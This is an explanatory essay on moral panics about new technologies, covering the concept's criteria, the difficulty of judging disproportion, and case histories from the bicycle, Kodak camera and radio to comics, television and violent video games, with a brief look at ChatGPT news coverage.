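# Moral panics about new technologies, from Google Glass to generative AI, and whether they predict adoption or harm

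## What is a technology panic, and what could it predict?

A technology panic is a burst of public concern and hostility over a new technology or its users that is out of proportion to the actual threat. Novels, radio and television all caused alarm, and Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes much the same worries returning with each new medium. The technologies themselves have had quite different outcomes. From 2013 on, people mocked Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen, and feared that wearers would film them secretly. Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. Teachers, artists and some AI researchers attacked generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, but its use still spread.

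Some people cite the history of technology panics as proof that critics of new things are always wrong, while others cite it as a list of warnings that nobody heeded. Both groups assume that early opposition helps predict what follows. Whether it does depends on what counts as a panic and which outcome it is supposed to predict.

### The concept and its five criteria

The idea of a moral panic began with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972), a study of the outcry over Mods and Rockers, two British youth subcultures whose members had scuffled at coastal resorts in the early 1960s. In the pattern Cohen found, an event or a group comes to look like "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. Then the trouble fades from view, or gets worse and becomes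 easier to see. Cohen called the people cast as villains "folk devils". In his introduction to the 2002 edition, he wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that it has been exaggerated, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, but not that it never happened.

Cohen describes a moral panic as a series of stages. In 1994 two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, instead offered a checklist of five features: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Critcher (2008) presents both models in *Moral Panic Analysis*.

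Concern means a rise in worry that shows up in opinion polls, press coverage or lobbying. In 1941, for example, the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Hostility means that people come to regard some group as an enemy of respectable society, as when critics of Google Glass called its wearers "Glassholes". Consensus means that at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the fault of that group. The American campaign against horror comics in the late 1940s and early 1950s came close to consensus. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, recount how the Catholic Church, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham and magazines such as *Time* and *Look* all condemned comics. Some towns held mass burnings, and Canada banned crime comics.

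The concept of a moral panic depends on disproportion, meaning public concern that exceeds what the objective harm would warrant. Cohen's account of a scare over home video is an example. After two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, the trial judge said that violent films might be part of the explanation. Newspapers focused on the horror film *Child's Play 3*, which one boy's father had supposedly rented, and *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later, a senior police officer revealed that checks on the family homes and rental lists had found no evidence that anyone had watched that film or anything like it.

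Volatility, the last criterion, means that a panic erupts suddenly and dies down quickly. The fear that computers would stop working on 1 January 2000, because their software could not handle the date, had mostly faded by the end of that month. This example illustrates volatility but few of the other criteria, since it had no folk devil.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the checklist leaves out two things that Cohen had seen, the soul-searching that goes with a panic and the belief that the offending behaviour is a symptom of some wider decline. Technology scares often involve the second. Orben quotes a worry from a *New York Times* article, published in radio's early decades, that the body could not "be kept up at the jazz rate forever", which was a complaint as much about the pace of modern life as about radio.

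### The trouble with disproportion

An observer can measure concern, hostility and consensus during an episode without knowing what effects the technology will have. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, did something close to this for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. They analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 alongside repeated surveys of the Dutch public, looking for growing attention, larger expected effects on society and a more negative tone. They found no clear sign of a panic in the news or among the people surveyed.

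Judging an alarm disproportionate means comparing its size with the size of the harm. With a new technology, most of the harm, if there is any, lies in the future, so anyone who calls the alarm a panic in the first year has already assumed that the harm will turn out small. Concluding from the label that the critics are mistaken is therefore circular.

Knowing the outcome helps only partly in judging whether a fear was exaggerated. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list the year-2000 computer scare among exaggerated fears because the problems that resulted were minor and scattered. But companies and governments had spent years repairing their software beforehand. One would expect few failures whether the alarm was needless or it prompted repairs that worked.

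Experts' intuitions about what is probably a panic can also be wrong. Garland describes Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to write a book debunking the claim that child pornography on the web was a major problem, but his research convinced him that it was, and he ended up trying to raise public concern.

Later evidence also cannot settle the whole question, because part of it is moral. Garland separates the empirical side of a threat (how many cases, how much damage, how large a risk) from the moral side, on which he thinks people will inevitably judge differently. With camera glasses, a researcher could count how often wearers film strangers in bars, but whether a stranger who never learns of the recording has been harmed is partly a moral question. People who answer yes will accept a level of alarm that others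 find absurd. Garland adds that analysts apply the label "moral panic" selectively. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several well-known scholars of moral panics declined to apply it to the American reaction, although they granted that the reaction fitted the model in most respects. He thinks they held back for ethical reasons, because they were unwilling to express scepticism in the face of so much grief.

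### Whether to keep the word

Some sociologists would drop the concept of moral panic. Cornwell and Linders, who studied the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, concluded in 2002 that the difficulties with disproportion made it "virtually useless" as a guide to analysis. Critcher collects other complaints, including that "panic" imputes irrationality, that "moral" cuts the subject off from related ones such as health scares, and that the models leave little room in practice for folk devils who fight back. This last complaint is especially relevant to technology, because a company with lawyers and a marketing budget can defend itself much better than a teenager on a scooter. Garland also sees a problem in public argument, where people routinely use "moral panic" to dismiss someone else's worry.

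Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, answers that the critics contradict themselves. They hold that nobody can measure concern against threat, and they also hold that concern about LSD was a reasonable response to the threat. His own method is to compare one harm with another. Alcohol in the 1960s damaged unborn children and gave some drinkers delusions, without provoking anything like the outrage over LSD, which the chair of a New Jersey drug commission in 1966 called more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Goode also lists clues that a panic may be under way:

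- atrocity stories that turn out to be false
- rare bad outcomes presented as typical
- words such as "plague" and "scourge"
- reporters and legislators who do not check whether the terrible things are happening
- proposed laws that would suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees
- activists who attach their own causes to the scare

These clues are useful for spotting careless claims. They are weaker evidence that a harm is absent, because people also use the word "epidemic" about real epidemics. The clues do not always work in time, either. One of Goode's main examples is a 1967 paper in *Science* reporting that LSD damages chromosomes, and the detailed refutation he cites did not appear until 1971.

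Cohen's defence is more modest and probably more useful. He grants that nobody can put symbols and emotions on a common scale with statistics, but many panics contain factual claims that social science can check. He argues that if a country receives about 200 fraudulent asylum applications a year, talk of a flood is out of proportion, whatever one thinks about asylum. The same approach suits technology. The claim that radio is ruining the young is hard to assess, but a study could test whether children who listen to crime dramas sleep worse.

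That suggests calling a reaction a "panic" only afterwards, judging case by case, and using plainer terms until then. A backlash is visible opposition from the press, the public or officials, whether or not it is justified. An early warning is a specific claim of harm that someone makes before the evidence has settled. It was a false alarm if good later evidence shows that the harm did not occur, and a missed warning if it was correct but nobody acted in time. Cohen later worked on the neglect of real harms, which he called denial, and Garland treats denial and panic as opposite ends of one scale of public reaction.

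### How technologies spread

Adoption is the share of people or households that own or regularly use a technology. The standard account of how it grows comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in 1962. Rogers observed that cumulative adoption usually follows an S-shaped path, the diffusion curve: slow at first, then fast as users persuade the people around them, then level as few non-users remain. He divided adopters by how early they come in, from the "innovators" who make up the first 2.5 per cent, through early adopters (13.5 per cent), an early majority and a late majority (34 per cent each), to the final 16 per cent, whom he called laggards. A common formula for the curve is the logistic function

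$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $A(t)$ is adoption at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets the speed and $t_0$ is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Early in the curve a future success and a future failure can look alike, since both have few users. That is why people look for other signals at that stage, opposition among them.

Radio shows the fast stretch of adoption, and also why adoption figures need to be labeled with what they count. Orben reports that Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 1.5 million in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. There were only about 35 million American households at the time of the last figure, so it cannot be a count of homes with a radio. In New York City, about nine in ten households had a radio by 1936, so household adoption there had little room left to grow while the number of sets nationally was still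 climbing steeply.

### Three predictions that people run together

Early opposition to a technology might predict that it will fail to spread, that it will do harm, or that the technology, the law or people's manners will change in response. Each prediction needs different evidence, and any one of them can be true without the others.

A backlash could in principle reduce sales or increase them, because opposition can also work as advertising. Garland cites research on Acid House record producers who did all they could to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves, because outrage brought free publicity. Dubèl and colleagues mention a study in which mass media attention increased the adoption of Twitter.

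Checking a prediction of harm requires evidence about health, safety, privacy or whatever else the critics named, and sales figures don't provide it. The popularity of radio doesn't show that people were foolish to fear it, just as a product's commercial failure doesn't prove that its critics were right about the danger.

The prediction that a panic will bring about change has the most support in the sociology of panics. Cohen allowed from the start that a panic might change law, social policy and even how a society sees itself. Critcher reports that case studies repeatedly find that panics lead to new laws, though often symbolic ones. After the Mods and Rockers affair, Parliament strengthened a bill on drugs and passed a law on criminal damage, measures that Cohen judged to be as much ritual as remedy. In Critcher's summary, Goode and Ben-Yehuda add that panics also shift what people regard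 as acceptable behaviour. These changes make it harder to judge whether panics predict harm, because a technology may turn out to be harmless as a result of rules its critics won.

Separating spread from harm gives four possible outcomes for a technology that met opposition.

| | Harmful | No good evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | The web, as a channel for child pornography | Household radio |
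| **Did not spread** | Concorde, the supersonic airliner | Google Glass |

Jenkins's findings justify the web's cell, but only for the harm they cover. Radio's placement is less certain than it looks. Orben observes that concern about its effects on the young has practically disappeared, but concern can fade without anyone having shown that the harm was absent. Concorde's opponents warned in the 1960s that its sonic boom would disturb everyone beneath the flight path. The boom did cause bystander harm (harm to people who did not choose to use the technology), and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, though fuel costs also contributed to that. Google Glass is in its cell partly because few people wore it, and not for long, so it had little chance to do harm. Nobody knows what effect ten million pairs would have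 had.

### What a backlash is worth as evidence

Four cases prove only that all four outcomes occur. To find out whether a backlash predicts anything, one has to know how often it precedes each outcome, and the likelihood ratio expresses this. For the prediction about spread it is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{backlash} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{backlash} \mid \text{failure})}$$

that is, the share of successful products that met a backlash, divided by the share of failed products that met one. A ratio above 1 makes a backlash a sign of success, and a ratio below 1 makes it a sign of failure.

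Suppose that 80 of 100 successful products and 80 of 100 failed ones met a backlash. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, so a backlash does not help predict whether a product in this set succeeded. Of the 160 products that met one, 80 succeeded, the same half as in the whole set. An inventor under attack therefore has no reason to take comfort from the fact that most of the successful products met opposition.

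The critics can make a corresponding error. Suppose there were 900 failures instead of 100, since far more products fail than succeed, and 80 per cent of them again met a backlash. Then 720 failures and 80 successes faced opposition, so nine in ten of the opposed products failed. But nine in ten of all the products failed too, so the ratio is still 1.

If instead only 40 of the original 100 failures had met a backlash, the ratio would be 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2, and learning of a backlash would double the odds of success from 1:1 to 2:1. In practice, it is harder to collect data on failures than on successes. People know about the radio scare because they know about radio, but when a gadget sells badly, criticism of it tends to be forgotten along with the gadget.

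The same formula works for harm if harmful and harmless technologies replace successes and failures. The result may differ, since opposition could be a fair guide to danger even if it doesn't predict sales. The timing of the opposition matters in both cases. Orben notes that widespread concern starts to appear as more people adopt a technology, so counting late opposition would make backlash look like a sign of success merely because popular things attract critics. Only opposition that came before adoption rose steeply can count as a prediction of spread.

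## What did people fear from earlier consumer technologies, and what happened?

Critics attacked each of the seven technologies below, from the bicycle to the violent video game, but all seven became common. These cases therefore can't show whether opposition predicts commercial failure. They do let us compare what critics predicted with what happened, where the prediction was specific enough to check.

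### The bicycle

Early bicycles had a huge front wheel, and few people other than athletic young men rode them. The "safety" bicycle, with two low wheels and a chain, reached the United States in 1887, and a year later makers offered a version that a woman could ride in a skirt. *The Mechanical Horse* (Guroff, 2018) describes the objections that followed. Charlotte Smith, whose Women's Rescue League lobbied Congress on behalf of "fallen women", said that cycling was leading girls into prostitution and that her tours of brothels confirmed it. She also predicted that, unless cycling was stopped, 75 per cent of cyclists would be "an army of invalids" within ten years.

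Some doctors shared her worry, because many people then thought the body had a fixed supply of energy that exercise used up. These doctors blamed cycling for a permanent stoop, for an irregular heartbeat they called "bicycle heart", and for "bicycle face", a wild-eyed grimace that supposedly came from the strain of balancing and never went away.

The medical profession as a whole was less alarmed. *Victorian women's 'bicycle face' scare* (MacKrill and Bartholomew, 2026) traces the term to a British doctor, Arthur Shadwell, and finds that a few physicians spread it through newspapers while most were sceptical. Medical journals of the time support this finding. An Atlanta editorial of September 1895, *Bicycling for Women*, ridiculed a local minister who had called women cyclists indecent and had claimed that "many eminent specialists" thought riding ruined their health. In June 1896, another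 editorial, *Woman and the Bicycle*, said that very few physicians would advise a woman against cycling unless she had a serious disease.

Officials mostly treated the bicycle as a traffic problem. Detroit required riders to carry a lamp after dark, according to Hour Detroit's *Hot Wheels*, and the city's police chased "scorchers", or reckless fast riders. Cities elsewhere set speed limits, though Friss says in *Bicycles* that they did little to slow the rise in accidents.

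Bicycle sales grew fastest while the warnings were appearing. Burr's *French Expansion, American Collapse 1890–1910* cites estimates that Americans bought 10,300 bicycles in 1885 and more than 60,000 in 1892. The market doubled between 1894 and 1895 and almost doubled again the next year. By 1896 about two million Americans rode, roughly 3 per cent of the population. The fashion then collapsed, and membership of the League of American Wheelmen, the main cycling club, fell from over 100,000 in 1898 to around 6,000 in 1902.

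Fear of invalidism doesn't explain the collapse. In Burr's account, the American middle class lost interest in riding for pleasure after the rich moved on to motor cars and workers took up cheap bicycles. In France, the number of registered bicycles rose every year from 1893 to 1914.

The many invalids Smith predicted never appeared, and regular exercise turned out to strengthen the heart. A few of the minor complaints were real. For example, long rides can numb the fingers because the handlebars press on a nerve in the palm. The moralists also correctly predicted that the bicycle would let young women go out without a chaperone. They considered this harmful, but the suffragist Susan B. Anthony said in 1896 that cycling had "done more to emancipate woman than any one thing in the world".

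### The Kodak camera

Before George Eastman launched the Kodak in 1888, people usually had to sit still for a photographer, so they knew someone was taking their picture. A Kodak owner only had to press a button and post the camera to the factory, which developed the film. Newspapers called the cameras "deadly little boxes" and their users "Kodak fiends". People feared that strangers would photograph them without their consent, then publish or sell the pictures.

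The feared misuse of photographs began almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* describes an amateur photographer arrested in 1888 for selling pictures in which he had put the heads of respectable women on other women's naked bodies. There were hardly any commercial models, so advertisers bought portraits from photographers without asking the sitters. In 1904 an Iowa widow, Elizabeth Peck, sat for a studio portrait that was used in newspapers across the country to show her endorsing a whiskey, though she did not drink. Some of the worst abuses involved professional studios and had little to do with hand-held cameras.

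Popular histories report that some beach resorts barred Kodaks, as did the Washington Monument for a time. These bans were local, and they had no visible effect on sales. The legal response lasted longer. In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Their argument about cameras ran in steps:

- While a portrait required a sitting, the sitter had at least an implied agreement with the photographer, and contract law could punish a photographer who misused the picture.
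- A camera that works by stealth removes the agreement, because the subject never deals with the photographer at all.
- The law therefore needed a right that holds against strangers, which they called the right "to be let alone", with damages or a court order as the remedy.

They would have allowed publication on matters of public interest, but would not have accepted truth as a defence, because a true picture of someone's private life could still wrong that person.

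RealClearBooks' *Privacy and the Good Life* (2024) credits the Kodak scare with provoking Warren and Brandeis's article. PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* (2021) adds that the elite had lost control of its public image because of cheap cameras. Both overstate the camera's role. Warren and Brandeis complained mainly about newspaper gossip and presented "instantaneous photographs" as one of the tools that made it worse.

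Courts did not adopt the idea straight away. A flour company printed the face of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on 25,000 advertisements without asking her, and she sued. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her, holding that the common law included no right to privacy. Its chief judge thought others might take the picture as a compliment. After a public outcry, the state legislature banned the use of a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. Georgia's supreme court soon recognised this kind of privacy right, and nearly every other state followed. Lake points out in *Kodak Camera* that women brought many of the important cases.

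These laws covered only part of what people had feared. Companies could no longer profit from a stranger's face, but photographers could still take a stranger's picture in the street.

Kodak had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905, but how many people used a camera is less certain. The *Smithsonian* article on privacy says that nearly a third of the population had taken up photography by then, while another article in the magazine says a third of households had. The country had about 18 million households, so Kodak could have supplied at most one in fifteen. For either figure to be right, other makers must have sold several times as many cameras as Kodak, the market leader. It is safer to conclude that the camera spread fast during the scare, helped by the one-dollar Brownie that Eastman introduced in 1900, and that the fear was justified.

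### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but it entered homes slowly. According to census figures, 35 per cent of American households had one in 1920 and 41 per cent in 1930. The share fell to 37 per cent by 1940 because many families gave up their telephones in the Depression. It passed 60 per cent only in 1950. Cost is a more obvious explanation for this than opposition, which was mild and scattered.

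Many telephone switchboard operators, most of them women, said that the crackle on the line made them ill, and the condition became known as "telephone tinnitus". MacKrill and Bartholomew group it with "Wi-Fi sickness", which they attribute to suggestion, because people who expect symptoms can develop real ones.

A more common worry was about manners and family life. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, proposed that its groups discuss whether the telephone made men lazy and whether it broke up home life and the custom of visiting friends. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who recounts this in *America Calling* (1992), examined telephone use up to 1940 and concluded that people mainly used the telephone to keep up the ties they already had. He found little sign that calling had replaced visiting.

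People also feared that others would listen in on their telephone calls. That fear was justified, although critics were wrong about the telephone's effect on home life. Many households shared a "party line", on which a neighbour could pick up the receiver and hear the conversation. The police listened too, and in 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that federal agents needed no warrant to tap a bootlegger's calls. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented, again invoking the right to be let alone. Congress restricted interception in 1934, and the court reversed itself in 1967.

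### Household radio

Radio was harder for parents to control than cinema because it was in the living room. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, complained that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day.

In a 1941 study of children aged 6 to 16, Mary Preston expressed this unease in medical terms. She called more than half of the children severely addicted to crime dramas and wrote that many of them consumed the dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". According to Orben, Preston also reported that the heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

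This kind of comparison cannot show that the programmes caused the trouble, because a sickly or anxious child who stays indoors has more time for the radio. Preston also counted films and radio together. Since no accepted test existed for addiction to either, her "more than half" is a clinician's judgement about how keenly children followed their serials.

Radio had almost finished spreading by the time she published, so her warning had little chance of stopping it. According to the census, 40 per cent of American households had a radio in 1930 and 83 per cent had one in 1940. Orben's count of sets shows similar growth, though its starting figure of 6,000 for 1922 is probably too low, since the government's historical statistics give 60,000 households with a radio that year.

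Officials licensed radio stations and assigned frequencies but largely let broadcasters decide what went into children's thrillers. In 1935 CBS, a major network, announced that its children's programmes would no longer present gangsters as heroes.

Nobody appears to have followed Preston's children into adulthood, so her larger fears remain untested. Her observation about sleep is plausible. In 1999 the communication researchers Kristen Harrison and Joanne Cantor asked about 150 American students whether a film or television programme had ever frightened them badly when they were young. Nine in ten said yes, and about half reported trouble sleeping or eating afterwards. These results support the modest claim that frightening stories can disturb children's sleep, but not the comparison with alcoholism. Whether radio did lasting harm is still unknown, although harm to half of a generation would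 probably have been noticed.

### Comic books

Comic books were a mass medium before the campaign against them peaked. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that average monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. Market surveys from the period found that more than 90 per cent of American children read comic books. Around a fifth of comic books dealt with crime or horror.

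Teachers, judges, librarians and parents' groups had objected to comics since the 1940s, but the loudest critic was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist. He treated children whom schools and courts had classed as delinquent, and nearly all of them read comics. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he argued that crime comics were a major cause of juvenile crime and harmed normal children most. He counted almost every comic on sale as a crime comic, including those about superheroes.

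A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings in New York that April and June. Its report said that most of the experts it consulted thought comics were unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent, though many believed comics might encourage a child who was already in trouble. The report also described a 1949 critique by the sociologist Frederic Thrasher, who objected that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. Wertham said he had compared delinquents with other children, but he never described the comparison groups or published the figures. Thrasher concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that comics were or were not significantly related to delinquency.

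Although the senators agreed that the question needed research, they thought publishers should remove anything that might do harm without waiting for proof. They said they did not want to censor, but warned that if the industry failed to regulate itself, "other ways and means" would be found.

Publishers had already given way in October 1954, when their new trade association adopted a code that banned vampires, werewolves and cannibals, and kept the words "horror" and "terror" out of titles. Good had to triumph "in every instance". The code also prohibited disrespect for the police and jokes about divorce, going far beyond the original complaint about crime. A former magistrate and his staff were to inspect every member's comics before printing.

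Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, later compared Wertham's book with his private case files, which the Library of Congress opened widely to researchers in 2010. In her 2012 article she concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", in words that SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes. Several of her examples appear in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*:

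- Wertham split the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appear to be five different boys.
- He left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films.
- He presented a boy who had abused another boy as a devotee of Batman. His notes show that the boy preferred *Superman* and crime and war comics, and that the other boy had previously assaulted him.
- He blamed comics for a 13-year-old girl's truancy and omitted her gang membership, her reading disability and the fact that she had run away from home. He had never met her.

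Tilley (2019), in *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies*, adds three more children. Wertham gave one of them, Richard, another name in his book and described him as a boy who shot at a policeman with an air gun and had learned contempt for the law from comics. The file shows that another boy fired the gun. Richard's favourite was Captain Marvel, because "they always fight the bad guys". Older boys had abused and terrorised him, and Tilley suspects that stories about ordinary people who become strong gave him some hope.

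Her finding discredits Wertham's evidence, but it does not by itself show that comics were harmless. Two other facts count against a large effect. Almost every child read comics, so reading them could hardly explain why a minority committed crimes. Juvenile court caseloads also kept rising in the later 1950s, after the code had removed horror comics from news-stands. Comics may still have had a small effect on a few troubled children, but Wertham was wrong to claim that they explained a large share of delinquency.

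The comic-book industry shrank sharply after the hearings, and many people blame Wertham and the senators. Television probably contributed too. Another of the three children Tilley discusses, 13-year-old Vivian, was reading fewer comics in 1951 because her family now had a television, according to her stepmother.

### Television

About 9 per cent of American households had a television in 1950, and nearly 90 per cent had one by 1960. As audiences moved to television, parents' groups, paediatricians and politicians feared that violent programmes would make children violent and that the set would take over their lives.

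After investigating comics, the Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency turned to broadcasting. Its record for 1954 includes a submission from a listeners' and viewers' campaign group and the broadcasters' own codes of practice. A later federal task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in American society. Orben argues that the task force went beyond the evidence, since a large British study by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues had found that television neither raised aggression nor dominated children's lives. In 1989 an editorial in *Pediatrics* warned doctors against playing down television's influence merely because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research". In 1996 Congress passed a law requiring new sets to contain a chip that let parents block violent programmes.

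Researchers have tested the claim about violence in three main ways, and the answers differ with the method.

Laboratory experiments give the strongest results. In the early 1960s the psychologist Albert Bandura showed nursery-school children a film of an adult beating an inflatable doll, and many of them copied the attack when they had the chance. Critics reply that the doll was a toy made for hitting, so the children may have been playing, without wanting to hurt anyone.

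Rowell Huesmann and colleagues interviewed children in the Chicago area in the late 1970s and followed up with 329 of them about 15 years later. Those who had watched more violent television as children were somewhat more aggressive as adults. The correlation was about 0.2, which means that the two measures shared about 4 per cent of their variation. The link remained after the researchers allowed for the child's intelligence and the family's social class, though they could not rule out every other difference between families.

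Television reached some places later than others, which created natural experiments. A Canadian town that researchers nicknamed Notel had no reception until 1973. Tannis MacBeth Williams and colleagues observed young children in its playgrounds before television arrived and again two years afterwards. Physical and verbal aggression had both increased, but not in two comparison towns that already had television. The study covered only a few dozen children. Karen Hennigan and colleagues compared crime in US cities that had television before the government stopped licensing new stations, from 1948 to 1952, with crime in cities that had to wait until the freeze ended. They found no consistent rise in violent crime linked to television, but theft did rise, which they suggested was due to envy of the goods on screen.

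In a 1994 meta-analysis, Haejung Paik and George Comstock pooled the results of 217 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between television violence and aggressive or antisocial behaviour, but a much lower one for criminal violence. The critics of television were therefore partly right. Violent programmes probably make some children a little more aggressive, but the evidence that they cause violent crime is weak.

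### Violent video games

Video games drew a new objection because the player commits the violence instead of watching it. In 1993, US senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's heart. The industry chose to regulate itself, as comics publishers had, and introduced age ratings in 1994. Alarm grew in 1999, when commentators linked the massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado to the killers' fondness for the shooting game *Doom*.

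California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011, by seven votes to two, as a violation of free speech. The majority thought the research showed at best a correlation with aggression. It also noted that the state's main expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, had found effects of about the same size from television, and similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

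None of this stopped teenagers from playing video games. A 2008 Pew Research Center survey found that 97 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 17 played them, violent or not.

Researchers agree that any average effect of violent games on aggression is small, but they disagree about whether it exists and whether it matters. Anderson and colleagues pooled studies with about 130,000 participants in 2010 and found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and long-standing critic of that work, pooled 101 studies of children and teenagers in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.06, which corresponds to less than half of one per cent of the variation. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled only studies that had followed young people over time, 24 in all, to test whether violent play predicted later physical aggression after accounting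 for how aggressive the players already were. It did, but the standardised coefficient was only about 0.1, and it fell to 0.08 after further adjustments.

Much of the dispute concerns measurement. In a common laboratory test, a player who has just finished a game chooses how loud a blast of noise an opponent will hear. Researchers have scored this test in many different ways, so they can choose, knowingly or not, a scoring method that produces a positive result. Journals also tend to publish positive findings. When Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's collection in 2017 to correct for this publication bias, the effect in experiments shrank considerably.

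Two later studies tried to avoid these problems. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein chose their analysis in advance, used official ratings to measure the games' violence, and asked parents to report on the behaviour of about 1,000 British teenagers. They found no link between playing violent games and aggression. Simone Kühn and colleagues had adults play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months and found no increase in aggression compared with people who played a peaceful game or none. Anderson's side can answer that an effect of 0.1 is easy to miss in samples of this size (the second study had fewer than 100 people) and that a small effect matters across tens of millions of players.

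There is much less dispute about serious violence. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reaffirmed that violent games are linked to outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was too little evidence to connect them with violent crime. Arrests of American juveniles for violent offences fell by more than half from their mid-1990s peak while these games became common. A national trend cannot rule out a small effect, but this one is very hard to reconcile with the wave of killers that some critics expected.

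| Technology | Main fear | Response | Adoption (US) | Verdict on the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Invalidism, "bicycle face", loose morals | Lamp rules and speed limits | About 2 million riders by 1896, then a collapse in leisure riding | Wrong |
| Kodak camera | Photographs taken and used without consent | Local bans; state privacy laws from 1903 | 1.2 million Kodaks sold by 1905 | Right |
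| Telephone | Decline of home life and visiting; eavesdropping | Limits on interception from 1934 | 35% of households in 1920, 62% in 1950 | Partly right |
| Household radio | Addiction, nervousness, poor sleep | Broadcasters' own rules | 40% of households in 1930, 83% in 1940 | Undecided |
| Comic books | Juvenile delinquency | Senate hearings and industry code, 1954 | Over 90% of children read them by the early 1950s | Wrong |
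| Television | Aggression and violent crime | Hearings, broadcasters' codes, blocking chip | 9% of households in 1950, nearly 90% in 1960 | Partly right |
| Violent video games | Aggression and mass killings | Age ratings; a state sales ban that the Supreme Court struck down | 97% of teenagers played games of some kind in 2008 | Undecided on minor aggression, wrong on a wave of killings |

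## Why do these alarms recur, and who drives them?

Critics made much the same charges against radio, comic books and television, and people noticed the repetition early. Sidonie Gruenberg saw the pattern in 1935 but still worried about radio, complaining that no lock would keep it out. In the same article, she listed what had alarmed parents before it: the cinema, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks. "Each such invasion finds the parents unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless," she wrote, in a passage that Orben quotes.

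### Orben's four stages

The psychologist Amy Orben noticed the same pattern while writing a doctorate on digital technology and social connection. According to Future, a magazine published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, she was looking for a historical anecdote when she found Mary Preston's 1941 article on radio addiction. It matched the argument she had been having about social media for three years. She named her four-stage model the "Sisyphean cycle", after the man in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever.

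Orben calls the opening stage panic creation. A new medium starts to fill children's time, and adults link it to a trend that already worries them, such as juvenile crime in the 1950s or teenage depression in the 2010s. Orben thinks the link is easy to believe because many people accept technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change and society can do little to steer it. In one survey she cites, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who doubt the danger are told that the real effects will take years to appear, a claim they cannot refute at the time.

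The next stage is political outsourcing. Politicians win attention by defending children against an industry, and blaming a medium is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. Matt Hancock, as British health secretary, promoted screen-time limits for teenagers and got good press, though Orben says little came of it. He is a better example than Orben's main one, Estes Kefauver, a senator who investigated comics in 1954. Orben says Kefauver made his name that way before running for president, but televised hearings on organised crime had already made him famous, and he had first run in 1952. Politicians then pass the problem to scientists by funding research, which reassures voters and gives the researchers money and prestige.

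The scientists now start from scratch, because they have no agreed theory of how media affect people and so cannot carry over what they learned from the previous medium. They first ask whether the whole technology harms all children. This is too broad to have a useful answer, so they go on to ask which children are harmed, by which content, and whether children who are already troubled seek out the medium. Cinema researchers had reached some of these narrower questions by 1933, and a radio researcher had done so by 1941. In 1951 another researcher, Seagoe, complained that "we seem to go through the same stages".

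In the last stage, a new panic begins. By the time good studies of the old technology arrive, it is part of daily life and hard to change. Public worry and funding then move to something newer, and few people are still asking the old question, even though nobody has answered it.

Orben supports this model with historical episodes and earlier reviews, especially a 1985 review by the communication researchers Ellen Wartella and Byron Reeves. Her cases are media that children used and that were already known for causing alarm, not a sample of new technologies, so they cannot show how often a new technology causes a panic. The last stage also fits some cases better than others. In 1996, three years after the hearings on *Mortal Kombat*, Congress was still worried enough about television to require a blocking chip. Orben acknowledges that researchers disagree about how quickly interest in an older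 medium fades.

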